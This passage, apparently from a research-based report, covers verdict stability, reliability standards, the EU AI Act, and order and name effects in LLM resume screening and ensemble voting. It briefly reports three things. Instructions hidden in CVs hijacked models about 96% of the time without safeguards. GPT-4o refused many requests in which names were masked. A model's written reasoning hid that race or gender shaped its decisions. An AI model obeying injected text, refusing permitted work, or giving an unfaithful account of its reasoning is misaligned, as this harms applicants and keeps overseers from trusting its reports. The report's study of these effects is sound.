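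| Good parts rejected | under 5% | over 10% |

In its worked example, an inspector judges 30 parts three times each. He gives the same verdict every time on 25 of them (83%), accepts faulty parts 7.4% of the time and rejects good ones 4.8% of the time. His consistency is marginal, his rate of accepting faulty parts fails, and his rate of rejecting good ones just passes. With only 30 parts, his true consistency could be anywhere from 65% to 94%, so it could fall in any of the three grades.

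The benefits office could copy this structure, with the strictest limit on refusing valid claims. Testing accuracy will cost more than testing stability, because experienced caseworkers have to agree on the right verdict for each claim, whereas a computer can count changed verdicts by itself. The office may therefore be tempted to test only stability.

### What exams and factories demand

AIAG's 90% is much looser than the office's requirement. The office's current model, with its 800 coin-toss claims, would meet AIAG's limit because it would give the same verdict three times in a row on 94% of claims. These limits are rules of thumb, and no theory establishes how much risk is acceptable.

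Psychologists usually state their standards as reliability, the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people. It equals the expected correlation between two equivalent testings of the same people. In a 1978 textbook, the psychologist Jum Nunnally called 0.90 the minimum reliability for important decisions about individuals and 0.95 the desirable standard, and found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted". Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked the book and found that he had accepted 0.70 only for the early stages of research, although many researchers believe he approved any reliability above that level.

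To compare these figures with a rerun disagreement rate, suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that people pass if they score above the median. If two testings have correlation *r*, then:

probability that the verdicts disagree = arccos(*r*) / π

We can see why by picturing a random point on a flat surface, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Two axes cross at the centre at an angle θ, where cos θ = *r*, and the point's position along each axis is one of the two scores. The scores fall on opposite sides of the median only if the point lies in one of two wedges, each θ wide. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full 2π, so the probability is θ/π. *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) derives the same formula algebraically.

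| Reliability | Where the figure comes from | Verdicts that disagree | Claimants in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | Nunnally, early research | 25% | 2,530 |
| 0.90 | Nunnally, minimum for individuals | 14% | 1,440 |
| 0.95 | Nunnally, desirable for individuals | 10% | 1,010 |
| 0.99 | Factories, a good measuring instrument | 4.5% | 450 |
| 0.99998 | The benefits office's 0.2% | 0.2% | 20 |

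A test that met Nunnally's desirable standard would therefore give one person in ten a different verdict on a second sitting.

The 0.99 comes from a factory test called a gauge study, in which several people measure the same parts repeatedly. Manufacturers commonly accept an instrument if the standard deviation of its measurement error is less than 10% of the standard deviation of all the measurements, and reject it above 30%. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variance that is error, so they correspond to reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.91. The 0.91 is almost the same as Nunnally's minimum. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* describes a rival scheme, by Wheeler, that puts anything above 0.80 in the top class. Wheeler's classes rate how well an instrument reveals a shift in a whole production process. Averages can reveal such a shift even when single measurements are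 poor, but an office deciding about individuals can't rely on averages.

The formula depends on the cutoff. If only the top tenth passed, a reliability of 0.90 would produce disagreement on about 6% of people instead of 14%, but 31% of those who passed the first time would fail the second.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) objects to all reliability cut-offs like 0.90, arguing that the size of the error in an individual's score is what matters. Reliability also depends on how much the people tested differ from each other. A test whose errors have a standard deviation of five points has a reliability of 0.90 if people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.50 if their true scores have a standard deviation of five. A benefits office whose claimants are mostly close to the threshold could therefore have a test with small errors but poor reliability.

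Licensing exams avoid much of this difficulty by using decision consistency. *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*, by Wolkowitz and Smith, defines this as the percentage of candidates who would get the same result if they took the exam again with no memory of the first attempt. NCSBN's *Reliability and Validity* (2020) explains that the American nursing exam uses such a statistic because ordinary reliability describes scores, but the exam's purpose is to pass or fail people. According to *What is decision consistency?*, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which accredits certification programmes, requires them to report the figure every year.

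Decision consistency is 100% minus the rerun disagreement rate, so the office's current model scores 96% and the office requires 99.8%. The office can measure this figure directly by rerunning the model on the same cases, whereas exam boards have to estimate it with statistical models because candidates who retake an exam remember the first attempt.

### What the law requires

The closest legal rule in the European Union is Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what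 measure.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no number for verdict stability, and *Recital 74* says only that performance should suit the system's purpose and the state of the art. No regulator seems to have set a number elsewhere. Some laws require bias audits of hiring software, but a system can treat groups equally on average while changing many individual verdicts.

It isn't clear whether the consistency wording covers verdicts that change on a rerun. A system that was 90% accurate every month would perform consistently in one sense, even if chance determined which 10% of claimants it got wrong. The duty to withstand inconsistencies within the system seems a better basis for a complaint about reruns, but "as resilient as possible" is open to interpretation.

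Article 15 does not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a public authority's system is already in use by the relevant date and its design doesn't change significantly, the authority has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes them, providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards could therefore make "consistently" measurable. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

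In the meantime, a buyer can set its own numerical stability requirement in the contract. Since Article 15 will require suppliers to declare their systems' accuracy anyway, the benefits office could also ask for the rerun disagreement rate, along with the number of claims tested, the number of verdicts that changed and the result for the worst-affected group.

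## Screening and ranking job candidates: position, order and name effects

An employer that buys screening software could write the same kind of stability limit into its contract, but it also has to decide how to present applicants to the software. Applicants compete for a limited number of jobs, whereas granting one benefits claim takes nothing from the next claimant. Each applicant's result therefore depends on the others, and the order in which a model reads them can affect who is selected.

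Suppose the benefits office advertises for a caseworker, gets 200 applications and has time for ten interviews. It could have a language model score each CV separately, compare CVs in pairs, or rank all 200 at once.

### Scores, pairs and lists

| Design | Requests for 200 CVs | Irrelevant features that can affect the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score each CV alone | 200 | Wording, name |
| Compare every pair once | 19,900 | Wording, name, position, label |
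| Rank the whole list | 1 | Wording, name, position, label, weaker candidates on the list |

(A label is a tag such as "Candidate A".)

Scoring each CV alone lets the fewest irrelevant features affect the result, but dozens of the 200 applicants may get an 8 on a scale of one to ten, and the scores give no way to choose among them. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, add that the model has to process the same job advertisement again for every CV, and does so without comparing the candidates. Other researchers favour comparisons because they consider relative judgments more consistent and closer to how people judge.

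A recent hiring test gives less support to having models compare candidates. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 CVs with known qualifications for 14 jobs and had 15 experts check the intended order of merit. They then gave the CVs to four models in six formats. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass or fail verdicts did. When the models compared candidates, their choices depended on the order of the CVs.

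### The advantage of coming first

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models for position bias across 70 professions. For each profession, the models read a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. They then chose again with the names swapped. In about 30,800 choices, the models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

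We can work out how many results this puts in doubt. Suppose a model sees every pair in both orders, and the first-listed candidate wins a share *f* of the time, so that each pair produces 2*f* first-place wins on average. A pair that keeps the same winner produces exactly one. A pair whose winner changes produces two if the first-listed candidate wins both times, or none if the second-listed one does. To bring the average up to 2*f*, the winner must therefore change in at least this share of pairs:

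share of pairs whose winner changes ≥ 2*f* − 1

With *f* at 63.5%, reversing the order would have changed the winner in 27% of Rozado's pairs. The CVs were deliberately similar in quality, so the share would be smaller among ordinary applications, but employers usually have to choose between similar candidates for the last few interview places.

The effect of listing order also depends on whether being chosen is good or bad for the person. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested 20 models on 24 kinds of choice between two people. When being chosen was good, as with a promotion or priority for medical treatment, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, the order had little or no effect. An employer that has tested its model for order effects on promotions therefore still has to test it on layoffs.

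The direction of the position effect can change within one task. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, sorted CVs into four levels of quality and had three small models compare CVs of the same level. The models favoured the first candidate listed when the candidates were strong, but later ones when they were weak. With three weak candidates, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku tended to favour the middle one. If the office used its best applicants to measure the advantage of being listed first, then subtracted that advantage from everyone's results, it would increase the error for weaker applicants.

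Position mattered more than gender in these tests. GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 93.6% of the time when both candidates were the same gender, and 92.8% of the time when it compared a man with a woman. These rates are high partly because Yin and colleagues chose closely matched CVs.

A position effect can be bias or noise, depending on how the office orders its files. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, an applicant called Adams gets the same advantage over one called Young in every competition, which is bias. Shuffling the files turns that bias into noise, because every applicant has an equal chance of being listed first. This is fairer across many competitions, but each result still depends on the shuffle.

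To remove the position effect from a single comparison, the office has to run it in both orders, so that each candidate appears in each position equally often. Researchers call this counterbalancing. Labels need to be counterbalanced too. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models chose A 52.3% of the time, which looked like a slight preference for men. The difference disappeared when he alternated the labels between men and women.

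### Ties and hidden preferences

Newer models are good at spotting clear differences between candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with CVs that exactly met a job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that each pair had a known better candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models tested, which included GPT-5, fell short of 95% accuracy. The models did worse when the two CVs were more alike. When two candidates had the same qualifications, the models often picked one even though they were free to choose neither.

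Yin and colleagues call a model's preference between two candidates robust if the same candidate wins when their order is reversed. If the winner changes, the model may have a preference too weak to overcome the effect of position, which they call fragile, or it may have no preference, in which case they call the model indifferent.

They illustrate a fragile preference with two options that a model values at 5 and 5.1. Call them Xavier and Yasmin. Whoever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature zero, the higher total always wins, so each of them wins when listed first:

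| Order | Xavier's total | Yasmin's total | Winner at temperature zero | Yasmin's chance of winning at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xavier first | 5.2 | 5.1 | Xavier | 37.5% |
| Yasmin first | 5 | 5.3 | Yasmin | 87.5% |

For the last column, suppose that a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's total. When Xavier comes first, he wins if that amount is above −0.1, which covers 0.5 of the 0.8 range. His chance is therefore 62.5% and Yasmin's is 37.5%. When Yasmin comes first, she loses only if the amount is below −0.3, so her chance of winning is 87.5%. Averaged over both orders, she wins 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the model rated them equally.

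At temperature zero, the comparison would look like a tie however often the office repeated it. At a higher temperature, repeated runs can reveal the preference for Yasmin. Yin and colleagues first tested this with paint colours. At temperature zero, the models chose almost entirely by position in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a clear preference for one colour. Results with CVs were similar, including one case in which a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other.

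Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, interpret order effects differently, as a learned way for a model to express indifference when it has to pick something. When they asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was A. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they cut it to $1,000. Their main evidence is that a mathematical model of preferences predicts a language model's other choices much better if it averages the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

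This evidence does not rule out fragile preferences. Averaging the two orders also cancels out a position bonus, so it should improve the predictions under either explanation. The car example also fits both explanations, since GPT-4o would give the same answers if it slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but the bonus for option A outweighed that preference. The repeated runs at temperature 1 test this more directly and show that at least some reversals hide a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models get larger, so the small models Yin and colleagues used may show more of them than a current model would.

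Both explanations give the office a reason to compare candidates in both orders, but they differ on whether it should then search for a hidden preference. If the model is indifferent, searching wastes money. If the preference is fragile, searching might identify the better candidate, but it might also reveal that the model slightly prefers Yasmin's name or her choice of verbs. A preference that weak is a poor basis for deciding who gets an interview, so the office should normally treat a reversal as a tie.

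### Weaker candidates and long lists

Adding a candidate whom nobody should hire can change which of the others wins. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, give an example with three nurses:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

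If both skills matter equally, candidates A and B are equally good. Candidate C is worse than A at both, so adding C should not affect the choice between A and B. But adding a candidate like C made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose A in all six occupations tested, and GPT-4 in five of the six. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Warning the models did not remove the effect.

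Counterbalancing does not remove the effect either, because Valkanova and Yordanov still found it after averaging the results over all six possible orders. They note that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under a false name. Both models are now old, so an employer would have to check whether a current one makes the same mistake.

Models also become less accurate when they choose from long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between five and 160 options, only one of them correct, in tasks such as medical diagnosis. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose early options. Adding thousands of irrelevant words to a short list did not produce the same decline, so the amount of text was not the main cause. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy, but accuracy still fell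 as the lists got longer.

Lin and colleagues tested two remedies on a small model: splitting the options into small groups and sending the winners to another round, and repeating the question with the options shuffled. With 160 options, each remedy raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two of the tasks. Neither task involved hiring, and both had a single right answer. The office wants its ten best applicants, so it would have to send several people forward from each group. Otherwise, the second-best applicant would be eliminated in the first round if they shared a group with the best.

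Du and Liu instead retrain the model. Their system, L3TR, changes how a model encodes the position of each CV and which parts of the input it can relate to each other. It recommended candidates more accurately than earlier systems on two real-world datasets. But the employer needs recruitment data for training and a model it can modify, so this approach would suit a large recruitment platform better than an office with one vacancy.

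### What a name changes

In Rozado's hiring study, the models chose the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. By the same formula as for position, the swap changed which CV won in at least 14% of pairs. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time, those with women's names averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. Comparison probably magnifies small effects because the model has to pick a winner. A difference of a tenth of a point can decide between two otherwise equal CVs but will rarely change a score from 7 to 8.

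Scoring candidates one at a time does not always remove the effect of a name, however. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models would choose to interview each candidate. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt also included a description of Meta from its public careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across all the tests, gaps by race or gender reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

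Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so a manager who read it would have seen no sign that they affected the decision.

Karvonen and Marks then removed most of the gap by editing the models' internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, **u**, that separates the groups. Whenever the model processed a new CV, they adjusted each activation **v**:

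**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v**·**u** measures how far the activation lies along the direction that separates the groups, and *b* is the midpoint between them. The formula moves every activation to that midpoint and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model has less information about which group the candidate belongs to. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model. The office can use this method only if it has access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide.

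Later estimates of the name effect vary in size. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste in any of their four models. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and female candidates in certain occupations, such as software engineering. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including the recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, score Japanese CVs one at a time. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore names and gender had no significant effect.

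Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, but this was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. The result therefore isn't evidence of how well masking works on real CVs, which may reveal gender in other ways. Even at temperature zero, 17% of the identical pairs received different scores, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points. Rerunning the same request could easily change an individual applicant's score by more than the average effect of a woman's name.

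Averages can also hide the effects of individual names. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, though Yin and colleagues had picked both as ordinary names for white American men. An audit that only compared men with women, or Black candidates with white ones, would miss this difference.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem in systems where one model summarizes a CV and another scores the summary. They generated nearly a million summaries, giving each CV eight names in turn, associated with different races and genders. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the candidate's fit for the job. The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the fourth sometimes changed a lot. In one case, a model credited a candidate with "the ability to direct staff" when the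 CV had an Asian woman's name, but only with "staff management" when the same CV had a Black man's name.

To see whether this affected decisions, two models scored the candidates' fit, and a candidate passed with at least 6 out of 10. Swapping one name for another changed the result at these rates:

| What the scoring model read | Flip rate with GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate with Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
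| The original CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence assessing fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups scored slightly higher than others on average when the models read the original CVs. These differences almost vanished when the models read only the sentence assessing fit, but more individual decisions flipped. Group averages alone would have hidden these flips, as in Priest's test with consumer complaints. The full summary did much better, so an employer that uses summaries should at least make sure the scoring model also gets the facts.

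When a new name changed the wording of an assessment unusually strongly, a rerun with the same name did so too in 72% to 88% of cases. Rerunning CVs is therefore an easy way to find most of the applicants whose results might depend on their names, and the office does not need to know anyone's race or gender to do it.

### A procedure for the office

The office should replace names and pronouns with neutral labels before scoring any candidates. This removes the most obvious clues, but not all of them. Karvonen and Marks found that models still favoured some candidates when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college. Deleting every such clue would also delete real qualifications. Masking can also lead a model to refuse the request. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced the name with a redaction marker, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests. The office should keep the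 names in a separate file so it can later check whether results differ between groups.

The model then scores each of the 200 CVs separately. Suppose six applicants get a 9 or 10 and 14 get an 8. The six go straight to interview, and the 14 compete for the other four places. If scores often move by a point on a rerun, applicants with a 7 should compete too, or the office could average several scores for each person. A model with a consistent bias, perhaps against people who have changed careers, would still exclude good applicants, so a manager should read some of the rejected CVs.

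Scoring each CV separately also does not protect against applicants who hide instructions to the model in their CVs. In Roy and colleagues' tests, these instructions worked about 96% of the time without safeguards, and less than 6% of the time when the system clearly separated the CV from its own instructions and rules.

Next, the model compares the 14 close candidates in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. That takes 182 requests, compared with 39,800 for all 200 applicants. A model that chose at random would pick the same winner in both orders half the time, so a single match is weak evidence, and the office should run each order several times.

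A win earns a candidate one point. If the winner depends on the order in which the two candidates are presented, the office records a tie and gives each half a point. This will sometimes discard a real but weak preference. Point totals also depend on which weaker candidates are in the pool. An applicant who sends a second, worse CV gains a point by beating it, so the office should remove duplicates first.

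Two candidates may still tie for the last interview place. The office could interview both or draw lots, but a manager should read their CVs first. A tie shows only that the model could not separate them, and the manager may notice at once that one has spent five years deciding disability claims.

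## Asking several times and combining the answers

When the benefits office compares two candidates in both orders, it is using a simple ensemble, which combines several runs, wordings or models into one verdict. The same idea could steady its decisions on benefit claims, but each kind of ensemble reduces a different kind of instability:

| What the office varies | What this can reduce | What remains |
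| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (it repeats the same request) | Chance differences between runs | Effects of wording and order, and the model's leanings |
| The wording of the instructions or the order of the file | Effects of one particular wording or order | The model's leanings |
| The model | Dependence on one supplier | Errors that the models share |

Repeating a request is the easiest of these, but it can't correct an order effect. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge across reruns of the MT-Bench benchmark, yet reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of items. If the office ran such a model 100 times with the file in the same order, all 100 runs would have the same order effect.

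### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a single run grants a claim with probability *p*, and the office takes the majority of *n* runs, where *n* is odd. The chance that the majority grants is the sum of the chances of every winning count:

P(majority grants) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs grant the claim. With *p* at 0.7 and five runs:

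| Runs that grant | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 0.309 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |
| Majority | | 0.837 |

Two single runs disagree on this claim 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two five-run majorities disagree 27% of the time (2 × 0.837 × 0.163). The benefit depends heavily on how far the claim is from a coin flip:

| Chance that one run grants | Two single runs disagree | Two 5-run votes disagree | Two 21-run votes disagree |
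| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 5% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, explains the pattern by adding two runs to an existing vote. They can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. If refusals led by one, both new runs have to grant, and if grants led by one, both have to refuse. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives:

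change in the chance of a grant = C(*n*, (*n* + 1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n* + 1)/2) × (2*p* − 1)

The last factor sets the direction. It is positive when *p* is above one half, negative when *p* is below one half, and zero when *p* is exactly one half.

Voting makes the model's more likely verdict even more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If someone with a valid claim has a 30% chance of being granted it in one run, a majority vote over five runs cuts that chance to 16%. The verdict is steadier, but its mean squared error rises from 0.70 to 0.84, because squared bias rises by more than variance falls.

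Across many claims, these effects can offset each other. In one of Liu's examples, a model is right 80% of the time on each of the easier cases, which make up 60% of the total, and 30% of the time on each of the harder ones. A single run is right 60% of the time overall. Five-run votes raise this to 63%, but larger votes bring it back towards 60%, because the majority answer becomes right on nearly all the easier cases and wrong on nearly all the harder ones.

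### What repeated runs achieve in practice

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how many runs a majority vote needs to give a stable result. It had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. A single run matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% agreement took a vote of about three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

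When strong models answer questions with clear answers, taking a majority vote may correct few errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests five times each. Taking the majority answer corrected 18 of its first answers and turned no correct answers into wrong ones. When the models in that study got a question wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

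### Varying the wording

Rewording the instructions can change the result of a vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also tested an equivalent prompt, with 20 runs of each version, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 comparisons. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered hard science questions 50 times under each of two sampling conditions, with the same prompt. The most common answer differed between conditions on 40% of questions, and on 17% even when one batch had been almost unanimous. Chance alone would hardly ever overturn a nearly unanimous vote of 50, so something probably affected whole batches.

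An ensemble can combine a model's answers to different wordings or inputs for the same case. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used this method to classify speakers at city council meetings. One model received each recording with three different sets of examples or surrounding context, and was right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the three had erred independently, but they made the same mistakes, which removed most of the possible gain.

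The office could require all the answers to agree instead of using a simple majority. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a model list the risks of an AI system from several paraphrases of its description. They kept a risk only if it appeared for every paraphrase that had produced any risks. This removed risks that depended on one phrasing, but it also left most potential risks classified as "not a risk". If the benefits office required six wordings to agree before granting a claim, it would also refuse more claims. If each wording independently had a 90% chance of a grant, all six would agree to grant only 53% of the time.

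The opposite rule suits emergency triage, where missing an urgent patient is the worse error. A hospital could treat a patient as urgent if any of three runs flags them. If each run independently catches 90% of urgent patients, the three together catch 99.9%. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of non-urgent patients, the three together flag 27%, and nurses have to examine them all.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

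The hope that several models will correct one another rests on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. If the voters are equally competent, vote independently, and are each more likely than not to be right, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that shared errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of a majority.

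Independence here means that, on a given question, learning that one voter is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is wrong. Voters can fail this condition even if they never talk to each other. Repeated runs of one model roughly meet it on a single claim, since each run draws its words afresh. But the theorem also requires the model to be more likely right than wrong on that claim, and a model that is right on 90% of all claims may be wrong on most of those involving chronic pain. Using different models is meant to solve this problem, because one might be right where another is usually wrong.

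### How often different models err together

Different models often fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random picks among the wrong options would have matched one third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

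Later measurements are no more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. Weaker models pulled the vote down, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 15 models with the same average accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 98%.

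Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. Let σ² be the variance of one model's errors and φ the average correlation between two models' errors. The average of *k* models' errors then has this variance:

σ² × [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] / *k*

With *n* independent models, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

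*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

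The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent votes. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. New wording, reversed labels and a higher temperature made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

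People seem to err more independently than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models combined were equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

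Even a different type of system may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev because it is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Language models nearly always repeated Jev's confident mistakes. They also repeated most of those tested from a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. Of 252 language model verdicts on Decider's most confident errors, 218 (86.5%) repeated its answer, compared with the 47.9% expected from the language models' general habits. Larger models from the same suppliers also repeated most of these errors. Combining several judges into a jury never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

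This does not prove that all automated judges share the same faults, for two reasons. Many of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so the correct answer was doubtful. And on one set of essays by English learners, the language models did not repeat the Decider's errors unusually often.

Shared errors also matter when separate organisations use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If one office's model wrongly refuses a claimant, another supplier's model may refuse them too.

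### What a vote hides

If 51 runs refuse a claim and 49 grant it, the claimant gets the same letter as someone whom all 100 runs refused. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much information this discards. When each of 14 independent advisers is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. Each vote for a verdict multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Six votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining two give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84.5%.

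A 51–49 split also has a margin of two, but the office shouldn't be 84.5% confident in it. If each run had a 70% chance of being right, about 70 of the 100 runs would agree. A 51–49 split is strong evidence that the model is about equally likely to give either verdict on this claim, and another 100 runs would reverse the verdict nearly half the time.

Some disagreement is normal in a large vote. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. The office should therefore record the exact count with each verdict, which also lets it send close cases to a caseworker. It should also keep the minority's reasons. If three of five runs refuse a claim and the office sends only the best-written refusal, the claimant never sees the arguments for approval from the other two.

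### Why temperature zero is not a remedy

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs, so the office can get a steady verdict without asking several times. But a claim on which the model was split 55 to 45 is still a close case, and the office can no longer detect this by rerunning the claim.

The verdict at temperature zero may not be the one the model gives most often under ordinary sampling. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about a claim in three ways. It starts with the doctor's letter 40% of the time and then always refuses the claim. It starts with the work history 30% of the time and with the claimant's own account 30% of the time, and in both cases it always grants the claim. Ordinary sampling therefore grants the claim in 60% of runs, but at temperature zero the model always starts with the doctor's letter and refuses.

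A majority vote over several sampled runs would usually grant this claim. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three sampled runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run did on average. It also found that turning sampling off made ratings more consistent but somewhat reduced performance.

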